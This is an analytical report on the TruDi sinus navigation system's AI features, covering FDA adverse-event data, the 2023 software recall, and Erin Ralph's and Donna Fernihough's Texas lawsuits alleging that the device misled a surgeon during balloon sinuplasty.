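*Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covers reports from 2018 to 2022 about all makers' sinus navigation systems. It counts 1,565 reports describing 1,857 events. The system did not work at all in 512 of these and was imprecise in 427. Only 23 were complications in patients, including 14 cerebrospinal fluid leaks and four injuries inside the skull. TruDi's eight early reports were a tiny part of the total.

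BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026) counts FDA reports for the product category that includes TruDi and its main rivals. There were 414 from July 2022 to June 2024 and 420 over the next two years. A general surge in reporting is therefore unlikely to explain TruDi's numbers in those years, but the figures do not show what happened around the AI launch.

The two sources can't be combined into one trend. DeviceClearance's *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* lists a total of 1,199 malfunction reports for the category, fewer than the 2022 study found in under five years. Many of the reports in that study must therefore belong to other product categories.

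TruDi's later total of about 24 reports a year was roughly 12% of the category's 209. Six companies have clearances in the category, so 12% would not be surprising for a popular system. The early figure of 2.3 a year looks more unusual, and low early use is an obvious possible reason. Without market shares, though, it is impossible to tell whether 12% is high or low for TruDi's share of operations.

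Two other comparisons look worse for TruDi:

- **Injuries.** About 10% of the later TruDi reports involved an injury, based on 10 people and 100 reports. For the whole category from July 2022 to June 2026, injury reports made up about 4%. With so few TruDi injuries, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Reuters may also have counted injuries in reports that the FDA's database classes as malfunctions, which would exaggerate the gap.
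- **Recalls.** The FDA's *TPLC*, a page that collects records for a product category, lists five recalls. Four came from Acclarent or Integra and one from Stryker. This could mean that TruDi had more faults than its rivals, or that its owners were quicker to recall products.

Neither comparison separates AI faults from other faults. At least three of the four TruDi recalls concerned calibration or combinations of hardware, and the injury figures cover every kind of fault.

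### Integra's reply

Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use, and that no credible evidence ties the system or its AI to the injuries. Its claim is much stronger for the AI than for TruDi as a whole, because nothing on the public record shows that the AI caused an injury. Reports rose after the AI update, but the update was also followed by more operations, new instruments and several hardware faults, and the published totals do not separate these factors. None of the injuries Reuters described comes with evidence of a wrong label or a bad path.

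Many of the reports include an allegation that TruDi gave the surgeon wrong information, so it is harder to accept that they show only that the device was present. These allegations may be mistaken, but they are some evidence. The recalls make them more believable, because Integra acknowledged in its recall notices that some TruDi parts could show an instrument in the wrong place.

The 2022 study of all sinus navigation systems also linked imprecision to harm. The odds of a cerebrospinal fluid leak were 16.5 times as high in reports of imprecise navigation as in reports of other device problems. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.66 to 74) because there were only 14 leaks. It could also be inflated, because a surgeon who has just caused a leak has more reason to suspect the navigation. But imprecise navigation is a plausible cause of such injuries because it can misdirect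 the surgeon, which a system that fails to start is less likely to do.

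## The 2023 TruDi software recall and earlier navigation errors

On 21 September 2023, Acclarent began a recall because TruDi was showing the tip of a curette, a tool for scraping away tissue and bone, in the wrong place. The FDA attributed the fault to a change in TruDi's software. Most of the injury reports about TruDi allege this kind of error, and in this case Acclarent acknowledged it. Reuters did not mention the recall in its investigation.

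### What went wrong with version 2.3.1

The recall, number Z-0127-2024, covered 141 navigation systems in 29 states and Washington, DC, that ran one of two builds of software version 2.3.1. When a surgeon used one of these systems with either of two curette models, the position on the screen differed from the real one. If both builds reached hospitals, Acclarent revised the update at least once without removing the fault. The FDA's record lists four possible consequences: a delayed or longer operation, a cerebrospinal fluid leak, impaired vision and structural damage to the base of the skull. It does not include the size of the error or the number of patients hurt, if any.

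Acclarent told hospitals to keep their curettes but to stop using them with the affected systems until they had software version 2.3.2. Since the only fix was new software, the curettes themselves were probably sound.

The FDA put this recall in Class II, the category for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where serious harm is unlikely. Damage to a patient's sight can be permanent, so the agency presumably thought serious harm was unlikely. That same month, it put a recall of a rival's software in Class I, the most serious category. The FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* describes that recall, which began six days after Acclarent's because of a software glitch in 2,109 navigation devices.

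As of 1 September 2026, the FDA still listed the TruDi recall as open, which means Acclarent had not corrected or removed every affected product. The record does not show how many of the 141 systems still needed correction or removal. The agency can revise the cause it has assigned until the recall closes.

*Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, a page by the law firm Morgan & Morgan, gives the software recall's number but wrongly dates it to October 2025, when Integra recalled TruDi's instrument adapters. That date would put the software recall more than two years after the second of the operations that led to lawsuits, but it actually came four months after.

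### Whether machine learning was involved

In its record, the FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" but does not describe the change or mention machine learning, TruSeg or TruPath.

The curette's design offers a clue about what failed. Innolitics' *TruDi Curette*, a copy of the FDA's 2020 clearance summary, puts the magnetic sensor about 1 cm from the tip, though another passage places it in the cup at the tip. If the sensor is set back from the tip, TruDi has to locate the sensor and then add the last centimetre in the right direction. A 10-degree error in that direction would move the icon by about 1.7 mm, and leaving out the centimetre would move it by 10 mm.

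No public evidence shows that either mistake happened, but a mistake of this kind would explain why the recall covered only curettes. Acclarent did not recall TruDi's probe, which uses an identical sensor assembly. If the magnetic tracking or the registration had failed, the probe should have appeared in the wrong place too.

The same reasoning makes machine learning an unlikely direct cause. TruSeg labels the scan, and those labels do not depend on which instrument the surgeon uses. A labelling error should therefore cause problems with every instrument, and it would not move the icon.

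An indirect role for the AI features is harder to rule out. Programmers might have broken the curette display while adapting TruDi's handling of instruments to those features. But they could also have changed the handling for an unrelated reason, such as adding the shaver blade that the FDA cleared in 2022. The proximity alerts may be older than the AI features, since in a November brochure Acclarent (2020) was already advertising the curette for use with a TruDi feature called Beacon. The company's design records for version 2.3.1 should show the reason for the change.

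The recall is stronger evidence of a weakness in the clearance system. Acclarent tested the curette against an accuracy limit of 2 mm RMS before the FDA cleared it in August 2020, but those tests applied to the software of that time, and a later update introduced a display error.

The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi two months before the recall, but the public summary of that clearance does not mention a problem with the curette. The date the company discovered the problem is not public, so the company may not have known about it when it applied for clearance.

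### Whether the fault could have affected the two Texas operations

Version 2.3.1 has no public release date, but the company's manuals help narrow it down. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020) covers version 2.1.1, and the 2022 edition covers version 2.3.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2020 | Date of the manual for version 2.1.1 |
| 30 September 2021 | Acclarent launches the AI features |
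| 8 March 2022 | Date of the manual for version 2.3 |
| June 2022 | First operation that led to a lawsuit |
| August to December 2022 | Allen and colleagues study operations using version 2.3 |
| May 2023 | Second operation that led to a lawsuit |
| 21 September 2023 | Acclarent begins the recall of version 2.3.1 |

Version 2.3.1 presumably came after 2.3, so probably after March 2022. It could have played a part in the June 2022 operation only if Acclarent released it and the hospital installed it within about three months. Surgeons in Houston were apparently still using version 2.3 later that year, although Allen and colleagues may have shortened "2.3.1" to "2.3". The timing fits the May 2023 operation better. Texas was also one of the states that received affected systems.

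The recall concerns a curette, which is a poor match for the two lawsuits because both involve balloon operations. A surgeon can use several instruments in one operation, but Reuters does not mention a curette in its account of either lawsuit. Both patients allegedly suffered damage to a carotid artery, which the recall record does not list as a hazard.

The fault also seems not to have affected most TruDi systems. If the number in use grew steadily from 2018 to the estimated 1,200 in October 2025, there were about 870 when the recall began, and roughly one in six was affected. The software version on each hospital's system and a list of the instruments used would show whether the recall is relevant to either case. Without those records, the recall shows only that TruDi's software could mislead a surgeon, not that it did so in these operations.

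### Earlier recalls of TruDi's suction instruments

Acclarent had recalled TruDi instruments twice before, both times because of calibration. On 6 March 2019, it began recalling three lots of suction instruments, which clear blood and fluid from the surgeon's view. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle* attributes the recall to calibration that made TruDi display the tip's orientation incorrectly. The instruments came with tips at 0, 70 and 90 degrees, and the FDA has a separate record for each angle.

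The much larger recall of 12 November 2021 covered the same three types. According to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments*, the instruments might not meet TruDi's accuracy specification, which could cause harm if the surgeon did not notice the error.

If the lot numbers are dates, the earliest of these instruments was made on 12 March 2019, six days after Acclarent began the first recall. The company therefore seems to have made miscalibrated instruments for more than two years after recalling others for a similar problem. Either the original fault persisted or the correction introduced a new one.

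The 2021 recall lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result, which makes it closer to the lawsuits in that respect than the software recall is. It began seven months before the first operation. Hospitals can reuse these instruments up to 30 times, according to the 2019 record, so a hospital that missed the notice might still have had a faulty one in June 2022. RecallCheck still listed the recall as ongoing in April 2026. But there is no public evidence that the surgeon used a recalled suction instrument in either operation.

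The 2023 recall is the only one of the five TruDi recalls between 2019 and 2025 whose stated fault was in the software.

### The FDA's 2017 warning

The FDA had warned surgeons about navigation errors before TruDi went on sale. The FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), dated 15 June, concerns systems that, like TruDi, track instruments without a frame attached to the patient's head. The agency had analysed data from several sources and found six groups of causes. Some of them match problems that TruDi later had:

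| Group of causes | What the FDA described | Documented TruDi example |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | Software anomalies, damaged or defective hardware | The 2023 software fault and the miscalibrated suction instruments |
| Human factors | Mistakes in setting up or using the system | None on the public record |
| Compatibility | Accessory instruments that do not suit the system | A similar problem with adapters and patient trackers, recalled in 2025 |
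| Anatomy | Tissue that shifts or changes shape during surgery | None on the public record |
| Registration and tracking | Poor registration, or movement of the patient tracker | Larger errors when trainees registered the patient |
| Image quality | Scans that are incomplete or not detailed enough | None on the public record |

Surgeons using other systems had encountered the problem earlier. *FDA Recalls Brainlab's Cranial Image-Guided Surgery System*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, describes a Class I recall over possible differences between the display and the patient's anatomy. Brainlab first notified users in April 2013, eight years before Acclarent launched TruSeg.

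The cause can be difficult to identify even when reports point towards one. *FDA, Medtronic Warn on Surgical Navigation Device*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, breaks down 196 reports about a Medtronic navigation device. Of these, 28 mentioned an instrument from another company, and 13 of those 28 (46%) involved a death or serious injury, compared with 23 of the other 168 (14%). The FDA could not determine whether the other companies' instruments had contributed, because the reports contained too little information. TruDi has no comparable public breakdown of reports with the AI features on and off.

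The FDA thought in 2017 that the benefits of frameless navigation outweighed the risks. It did not tell surgeons to stop using any system, but gave them detailed advice, including:

- Repeat the landmark check throughout the operation.
- If the system still seems inaccurate after troubleshooting, do not rely on it.
- Install software updates that the manufacturer recommends for safety.
- Inspect instruments before use, and do not use any that are visibly damaged or that someone has dropped.
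- Keep metal objects and other sources of interference away from magnetic systems.
- Attach the patient tracker to a rigid part of the body close to the target, because the system can't immediately detect that the tracker has moved.

Updating from TruDi 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 would have helped hospitals, but an earlier update had introduced the fault.

The landmark check could have caught the curette error if the error was large enough to see and the surgeon did the check with the curette itself. A surgeon who used the probe instead would probably have seen the icon in the right place, and could then have switched to the curette without knowing that its displayed position was wrong. The FDA's advice did not cover software that mislabels the anatomy.

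## Erin Ralph's stroke and her attempt to question Acclarent before suing

Erin Ralph, a mother of four, had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, about nine months after Acclarent announced TruDi's AI features. She then had a stroke. Before she eventually sued, she went to court to find out what the software had done, and much of the public information about her case comes from that attempt.

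### The operation and the stroke

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, cites a court filing for the date of the operation, 23 June 2022 (*Incident 1436*, 2026). The surgeon, Marc Dean, was also a paid consultant to Acclarent. According to Ralph's lawsuit, Dean used TruDi to confirm the position of his instruments inside her head.

Ralph alleges that the operation injured a carotid artery and that a blood clot followed. A clot in a carotid artery can break loose, travel to the brain and cut off part of its blood supply. Reuters reported that her stroke became apparent after she had left the hospital. She returned and spent five days in intensive care, according to her supporters' fundraising page. Surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she told a blog about stroke victims that she was still in therapy,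 found it hard to walk without a brace and was trying to recover the use of her left arm.

There is little reason to doubt that Ralph had a severe stroke, but her medical history alone isn't enough to determine whether TruDi misled the surgeon.

### The causes her lawyers considered

When Ralph first went to court, she did not claim to know what had gone wrong. Justice Brian Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, lists the possibilities she wanted to investigate:

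- **The surgeon.** Dean might have been negligent, including in how he used the device.
- **The neuromonitoring.** Neuromonitoring staff record electrical signals from the brain and nerves during surgery so that the team can spot damage early. The doctor responsible might have misread the signals or failed to pass on a warning.
- **The device.** The navigation system might have been defective, particularly because it used AI to map the sphenoid sinus and show the surgeon where he was inside it.

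Ralph already had an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from Dean, and her lawyer had questioned a representative of the neuromonitoring company under oath. Her lawyer told the court that neither had established the cause of her stroke. The company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly. That doesn't rule out an injury to the artery, because the signals could have looked normal throughout the operation if the clot reached her brain only afterward.

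The lawyer also said that Dean, according to his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". This is surprising, because a surgeon who knew he was in the sphenoid sinus would also have known that the artery was close. If the lawyer summarised the records fairly, Dean may have thought his instrument was somewhere else. TruDi could have shown the tip in the wrong place, or Dean could have misjudged the position himself. A court order keeps the records from the public, so outsiders can't check the summary.

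Even if the device was defective, the fault was not necessarily in its AI. Ralph's petition covered both TruDi and the Navigation Balloon Dilation System, the Acclarent balloon product used with it. Poor calibration of the balloon instrument could have misplaced the icon, as happened with TruDi's suction instruments. Several causes could also have combined, for example if the screen was wrong and the surgeon missed a chance to notice.

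### How Texas lets people ask questions before suing

In most American courts, a person has to file a lawsuit before making the other side hand over documents or answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. In Texas, Rule 202 of the Rules of Civil Procedure lets a person ask a judge for permission to question someone under oath, in a deposition, before any lawsuit exists. The person can use the deposition to secure testimony for a suit they expect or to investigate whether there is a claim at all. The law firm Strasburger quotes the Texas Supreme Court as saying that no other American jurisdiction allows such broad discovery before a suit.

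The judge must order the deposition "if, but only if" one of two conditions holds, according to *Rule 202.4. Order* (1999):

1. The deposition may prevent a failure or delay of justice in a suit that the person expects.
2. The likely benefit of using the deposition to investigate a potential claim outweighs its burden or expense.

Ralph's case depended on the second condition. The Texas Supreme Court has told judges to strictly limit such depositions, partly because it can be unfair to question people before telling them what the dispute is about.

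Patients face a further restriction. In *In Re Jorden* (Brister, 2008), the Texas Supreme Court held that they cannot use Rule 202 for health-care claims until they have served an expert report summarising how each defendant fell below the standard of care and caused the injury. This is difficult for a patient who suspects either the surgeon or the software, because an expert judging whether the surgeon was careless would want to know what the screen showed, and the surgeon is one of the few people who can say. The restriction may explain why Ralph had a written statement from Dean rather than a deposition, although she did depose the neuromonitoring company under Rule 202.

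### What the trial court granted

Ralph filed her petition in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth. She asked to question an Acclarent representative and requested a wide range of documents and data, including all of Acclarent's reports and communications with Dean about "any misdirection or deviation with the artificial intelligence component" of TruDi.

Her lawyer also asked whether Acclarent's own engineers had redesigned the software or had worked with another company, and who had checked that they were not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". This was a good question to ask about TruSeg, because Acclarent has not published how often the software mislabels a scan.

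The trial court granted the petition, ordered Acclarent to produce the documents and submit to the deposition by 1 June 2024, and later refused to reconsider. Texas law allows no ordinary appeal against such an order, so Acclarent asked the Fort Worth Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes a lower court correct a clear error. The trial court paused its order while the appeals court considered the request.

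### Why the appeals court reversed the order

On 7 June 2024, the appeals court ruled for Acclarent. In a judgment by Walker, it told the trial court to withdraw the order and deny Ralph's petition, and it required Ralph to pay the costs of the proceeding.

Ralph's main problem was that she had not explained why she needed the deposition before suing. Her petition said that the benefit outweighed the burden and that she could not get basic facts any other way, but Walker found that these statements mostly repeated the rule's wording. Her lawyer argued that Acclarent should have to prove the deposition would be burdensome. The court disagreed, because the person requesting the deposition must prove that it is worth the burden. It also cited a 2006 Texas decision, which held that finding out whether a claim is legitimate is not enough of a benefit by itself.

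Her lawyer gave more specific reasons at the hearing. He said that product-liability suits are slow and expensive, and that Ralph did not want to file one unnecessarily. The time limit for suing would expire on 21 June 2024. He also feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and seek a quick dismissal, possibly by arguing that federal law overrode her claim. The two sides disputed whether a lawyer's statements at a hearing count as evidence. The appeals court did not decide that, because it thought the statements were insufficient even if they did.

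The court also thought Ralph already had a good deal of information. Her lawyer had said that, since Acclarent added AI, surgeons and hospitals had complained of instruments ending up in the wrong parts of the sinuses. He had also mentioned a voluntary recall. The court treated these statements as an admission that she had evidence of a defect.

That evidence was weak on what happened in Ralph's operation in Fort Worth. Complaints from other hospitals cannot establish it, and if her lawyer meant the 2023 recall, that recall concerned curettes, not balloons. He also told the court that Acclarent had added AI "a couple of years" before the operation, but the company had announced it less than nine months before. Still, a plaintiff does not have to prove a case before filing it, and the court was probably right on that narrower point. Ralph lacked evidence that would help her decide whether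 the suit was worth bringing.

One of the lawyer's arguments about cost was that a company specialising in AI could simply ask its AI to find the documents. The court answered that the rule had not changed and that searching electronic records is not automatically quicker or cheaper than searching paper.

The court decided only whether Ralph could question Acclarent before suing, not whether TruDi or its AI was defective. Neither side can therefore fairly use the ruling as evidence on that question.

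### What Acclarent offered instead

When Acclarent asked the trial court to reconsider, its lawyer offered Ralph an affidavit that would name the AI's supplier and provide information about whether the FDA had approved including the AI in the device. Ralph's lawyer replied that he needed a deposition to be sure the information was accurate and complete. The appeals court counted the offer against her because she could have gotten some of the answers without a deposition.

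The offer covered only part of what she would have needed to know:

| Question | Where the answer probably is | Part of the offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the AI? | Acclarent's contracts | Yes |
| Did the FDA review it? | Acclarent's or the manufacturer's regulatory files | Yes |
| How accurately did the software label anatomy? | Test results held by the manufacturer or AI supplier | No |
| Had Dean reported problems to Acclarent? | Their correspondence | No |
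| Were the AI features on during Ralph's operation? | The system's log, if it records this | No |
| Where did TruDi show the instrument when the injury happened? | The log and any saved images | No |

The affidavit would still have been useful because it might have settled whether the 2021 software had its own FDA clearance, which the public record leaves in some doubt. Acclarent's willingness to name a supplier suggests that another company provided at least part of the AI, although the 2021 announcement did not mention one. But even if Ralph had learned both facts, she might still not have known whether the AI was running during her operation.

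A deposition might not have told Ralph what the software did either. Acclarent's representative could have described how the software was designed and tested, but would have needed the records of her operation, which might have been at the hospital, to say what appeared on the screen. Even with the log, Ralph's lawyers would have needed help to read it, because the tools for displaying TruDi's logs are not on sale. An injured patient may therefore need cooperation from the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, all of whom may fear a lawsuit, to find out what the software did.

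### Whether the court was right

Lawyers who defend drug and device companies welcomed the decision. In a June 2024 post on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, Michelle Yeary argued that Ralph had offered little more than a wish to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and that this did not outweigh the burden on Acclarent or its rights to privacy and due process. She could not understand why Ralph's side would accept the information about the AI only from a deposition. She thought the deposition would have been "all burden to one side and all benefit to the other", since Ralph was unlikely to agree to be questioned in return. She also wrote that people who want to see a company's internal records should first be committed enough to sue.

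This is a reasonable reading of Texas law, because Ralph's petition did not give the explanation that earlier decisions required. The approaching deadline did not help her much, since she would soon have to sue or lose the claim, and suing would let her seek the same documents through ordinary discovery. Her petition also said that she wanted to avoid complaints under Rule 13, which lets Texas judges punish groundless suits brought in bad faith or to harass. She probably had little to fear from that rule, since she could point to a recall and complaints from other surgeons.

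An early deposition might have benefited Acclarent as well as Ralph. If Acclarent could have shown that the AI was off, or that TruDi had displayed the instrument correctly, she might have dropped the product claim and saved both sides years of litigation. The lawyer's worry about federal court was also more serious than the defence view suggests. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint for containing too few facts before the plaintiff gets any discovery, and in a software case the defendant may hold most of those facts. But the court had little room to consider this argument because Ralph's written petition had not made it.

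### The Dallas County lawsuit

Ralph then sued Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County District Court. The case number, DC-24-08801, indicates that she filed in 2024, presumably in the two weeks between the ruling and the deadline her lawyer had given.

Ralph's central claim is that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. She alleges that the system's AI contributed to her injuries, whereas her earlier petition raised a defective device as only one possibility. The change does not necessarily mean that she had found new evidence, because she could no longer wait for an answer without risking her claim.

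One of the two Texas suits also alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before Acclarent changed the software to include AI. Reuters did not say which suit. The comparison is sensible because the older software is a real alternative, not a hypothetical one. But to support it in Ralph's case, her lawyers would need to show that the older version would probably have prevented her injury. If the cause was a bad registration or a miscalibrated instrument, the older version could have failed in the same way.

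Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed TruDi.

Ralph still had trouble getting evidence after she sued. On 27 January 2025, according to the court filing cited by the AI Incident Database, she asked the court to compel Dean to provide discovery. The motion's title describes him as a "nonparty", so she was not suing the surgeon at that point. This fits her claim that the device misled him, but it doesn't show that she had ruled out a mistake on his part, because plaintiffs also leave people out of lawsuits for tactical and procedural reasons.

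A protective order now covers Dean's records, restricting how people in the case can use or share them. Such orders are common when the evidence includes medical records or trade secrets. Ralph's lawyers may therefore know much more than the public does about what happened in the operating room, and the lack of public evidence should not count heavily against either Ralph or Acclarent.

The database lists TruPath, the route-planning feature, among the AI systems allegedly involved. This is not evidence that Dean used it, because the entry relies mainly on the Reuters investigation, which did not report that TruPath was running during Ralph's operation.

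Reuters described the suit as ongoing in February 2026. *Erin Ralph*, a later page in the AI Incident Database, still listed only the allegations and the companies' denials. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a verdict, settlement or dismissal.

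## Donna Fernihough's lawsuit and the companies' defences

Eleven months after Erin Ralph's operation, the same surgeon, Marc Dean, used TruDi in another balloon sinuplasty, this time on Donna Fernihough. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates the operation to 19 May 2023. Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the procedure, that blood "was spraying all over", including on an Acclarent representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke the same day.

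A bleeding carotid artery can starve the brain of blood, and doctors sometimes have to block it to stop the bleeding. Nobody noticed Ralph's stroke until she had left the hospital, so it is hard to say when during the operation she was injured. If Fernihough's account is right, the bleeding shows when her injury happened, which should make it much easier to find out what TruDi was showing at the time.

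Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. Texas usually gives people two years to sue over an injury, so she probably filed by May 2025. Her case depends mostly on Texas law because federal courts apply state law to injury claims like hers. She alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI "caused or exacerbated" the system's tendency to be inaccurate and unreliable. Acclarent denies her allegations.

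Carotid injuries are rare in sinus surgery, so two in less than a year under the same surgeon seem unlikely to be chance alone. Possible explanations include Dean's technique, a fault in a particular instrument, unusually difficult anatomy and TruDi itself. Because the cases share a surgeon as well as a device, the second adds less to the evidence against the AI than it would if a different surgeon had operated. Public reports mention no finding that Dean was at fault, and Reuters does not list him among Fernihough's defendants.

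### What she alleges about the decision to add AI

Fernihough's suit contains the most specific public allegations about how TruDi got its AI features. She alleges that:

- In 2021 Acclarent's president, Jeff Hopkins, pushed to add AI "as a marketing tool", so that the company could claim the device had new technology.
- Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan, and he warned them of "issues that needed to be resolved".
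- Acclarent went ahead anyway and "lowered its safety standards" to get the product to market quickly.
- The company set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the technology before building it into TruDi.

Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. Its reporters could not see the material Fernihough submitted to support her claims, because a protective order covers it. Hopkins did not respond to their request for comment.

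Acclarent's launch announcement, republished in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, promoted the software as the company's first AI-powered product for ear, nose and throat surgery and promised "reliable and efficient" planning and navigation. But companies also advertise real improvements, so the software could have worked well even if Hopkins wanted AI mainly for publicity.

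The alleged warning would matter more, because it would show that Acclarent had heard about a problem before the launch. How much more depends on what the "issues" were, since a surgeon might have complained that the software put the edge of the brain in the wrong place, or only that the menus were confusing. The claim about lowered standards is also hard to assess, because TruDi had no published standard for labelling anatomy before 2021. Fernihough would need to show that Acclarent had an earlier, stricter target and gave it up.

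### What 80% accuracy could mean

An accuracy of 80% means very little unless the reader knows what the company measured, though it sounds alarming for a device that surgeons use next to the brain. The table shows some things the company may have measured.

| What the 80% might refer to | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Scans with every structure labelled correctly | One patient in five has at least one wrong label |
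| Individual structures labelled correctly | If a scan has ten structures and errors are independent, only about 11% of scans are entirely right |
| Overlap between the software's outline and an expert's | The outline could be off by about 0.8 mm for an artery 5 mm wide, or 3.2 mm for an eye 24 mm wide |
| Alerts that sound when an instrument gets too close | One dangerous approach in five brings no warning |
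| Displayed positions within 1 mm of the true one | Roughly what Allen and colleagues found when they tested TruDi's tracking in real operations |

The overlap figures assume that the software draws an outline of the right size and shape but shifts it sideways. Engineers often score segmentation by overlap, which penalises small structures heavily, because a shift of less than a millimetre can remove much of the overlap on a thin artery. An 80% overlap could therefore be respectable for the carotid but poor for the eye. Two experts who outline the same artery by hand won't match perfectly either.

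The figure might not be damning. A surgeon could consider the result in the last row good navigation, even though a critic could call it "only 80% accuracy".

But if the figure referred to missed alerts, it would be a serious problem, because a surgeon who had come to trust the alerts would get no warning one time in five. The 80% was allegedly a goal, so the finished software might have done better or worse. The test protocol and final results would answer most of these questions, since they should show which structures the company tested, on how many scans, against whose outlines, and what score counted as a pass.

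### The surgeon's payments

Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014. By the end of 2024 the company had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees, according to Reuters' review of Open Payments, a federal database of companies' payments to doctors. At least $135,000 of that related to TruDi. Dean's lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and ongoing litigation. Integra said that Dean is no longer a TruDi consultant and that the payments he received after it bought Acclarent were for meals.

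Such payments are legal and common, and device companies need advice from surgeons. They do complicate both sides' accounts, though.

Dean's consulting work helps Fernihough's case by making the alleged warning more believable, since Acclarent would naturally have asked a paid adviser about a new feature. It also lets her argue that Dean had a financial reason to use TruDi. But if he knew the system well, he should have been harder to mislead than most surgeons. He also used TruDi in her operation nearly a year after Ralph's, and the defendants could argue that he would not have done so if he thought the software was dangerous. That argument would be weaker if he did not know what had caused Ralph's stroke or thought the problems had been fixed.

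As a paid consultant, Dean has a reason to protect the company, but as a surgeon whose patient had a stroke, he also has a reason to blame the equipment. Doctors have shown some concern about this kind of liability. The law firm Troutman (2024) noted that the American Medical Association had asked Congress to help shield doctors from malpractice claims involving devices with AI software. If Dean testifies, a jury will have to weigh both motives. The payments are not evidence of what was on the screen on 19 May 2023.

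### Whether Acclarent was only a distributor

Acclarent's other main defence is that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Under Chapter 82 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a company that only sells a product is generally not liable for defects in it unless the injured person proves one of several exceptions.

The FDA's 2020 clearance papers support this defence because they list Biosense Webster's Israeli company as the manufacturer. Innolitics' copy of the papers shows that Biosense Webster's American company was the applicant and that an employee of the Israeli company wrote the summary.

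The same papers also suggest that the two businesses worked closely together. The applicant's contact person was a regulatory affairs manager at Acclarent, and the summary carries Acclarent's logo. Biosense Webster gave the same address in Irvine, California, that the FDA's record of the 2023 software recall lists for Acclarent. That record also names Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", but this is a standard label on the form, so it doesn't show that Acclarent made anything.

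A shared address doesn't prove much either, since both businesses belonged to Johnson & Johnson at the time. The papers are good evidence about who built the hardware, but they date from January 2020, twenty months before Acclarent announced the AI features, so they are poor evidence about who designed TruSeg and TruPath.

Texas law defines a manufacturer broadly enough to include the designer of a component, provided that the company also puts the product or component on the market. If Acclarent designed part of the AI software, it might not count as a mere seller at all. If it didn't, these exceptions could still apply:

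- **It took part in the design.** This is probably Fernihough's best route. Johnson & Johnson's 2018 announcement credited Acclarent with developing TruDi alongside Biosense Webster. If Acclarent also chose the accuracy target for the AI, as she alleges, it is hard to see how it played no part in the design.
- **It altered the product, and the change caused the harm.** Adding the software to an existing device might qualify, if Acclarent was the company that added it.
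- **It had substantial control over an inadequate warning, and the inadequacy caused the harm.** TruDi's manuals carry Acclarent's name, though the manufacturer could have written the text.
- **It knew about the defect when it supplied the product.** Dean's alleged warning would help here, but only if it concerned the defect that injured Fernihough.
- **It made a false factual claim that the injured person relied on.** This one looks difficult. The launch announcement was for surgeons, and Fernihough would have to show that she relied on such a claim herself.
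- **The manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.** Fernihough may not need this exception, because she has sued several manufacturers. A foreign company can't assume that it is out of reach, either. In *Riddley v. CooperSurgical, Inc* (2024), a court in the same federal district held that it had jurisdiction over all the defendants at that stage, including a British device company.

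Branding TruDi as its own would probably not be enough to make Acclarent a manufacturer. In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong* (2008), a dispute over who should cover a seller's losses, the Texas Supreme Court refused to treat a company as a manufacturer under Chapter 82 merely because it had presented itself as one.

The distributor defence concerns who should pay, not whether AI contributed to the injury, and it could succeed even if the software was badly defective. Now that Integra owns Acclarent, holding the manufacturer responsible would shift blame from Integra's subsidiary towards Acclarent's former parent, although the sale agreement may divide the cost differently.

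### What Texas law requires her to prove

To recover for a design defect, Fernihough has to show that TruDi's design made it unreasonably dangerous, that a safer alternative design existed, and that the defect was a producing cause of her injury. A producing cause is a substantial factor without which the injury would not have happened. The alternative design must have been feasible when the product was sold, and likely to prevent the injury or significantly reduce its risk without making the product much less useful.

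The version of TruDi without AI is an obvious alternative, as it would be in Ralph's suit, but it might not have protected Fernihough. If TruSeg failed to warn Dean that he was near the artery, a version without it would not have given him an automatic warning based on TruSeg's labels either. Fernihough would have to argue that Dean took less care because he relied on the alerts, or that a wrong label or path led him towards the artery. A better alternative for her might be the same software with more accurate labels or an earlier alert.

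To prove **failure to warn**, she has to show that the companies knew or should have known about a risk and did not adequately warn of it, and that a proper warning would have made a difference. With prescription medical products, the warning generally has to reach the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor decides what to use. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the learned-intermediary rule, to a prescription drug in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), and federal courts in Texas also apply it to devices.

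Under this rule, Fernihough's strongest allegation about what Acclarent knew may also weaken her claim that it failed to warn Dean. If he told Acclarent in 2021 that the AI had unresolved problems, he already knew about at least some of them. The defendants can argue that a stronger warning would have told him nothing new and would not have changed what he did. She could answer that Dean knew of some early problems but not how often the finished software made mistakes, or that he reasonably assumed Acclarent had fixed the problems before selling the software.

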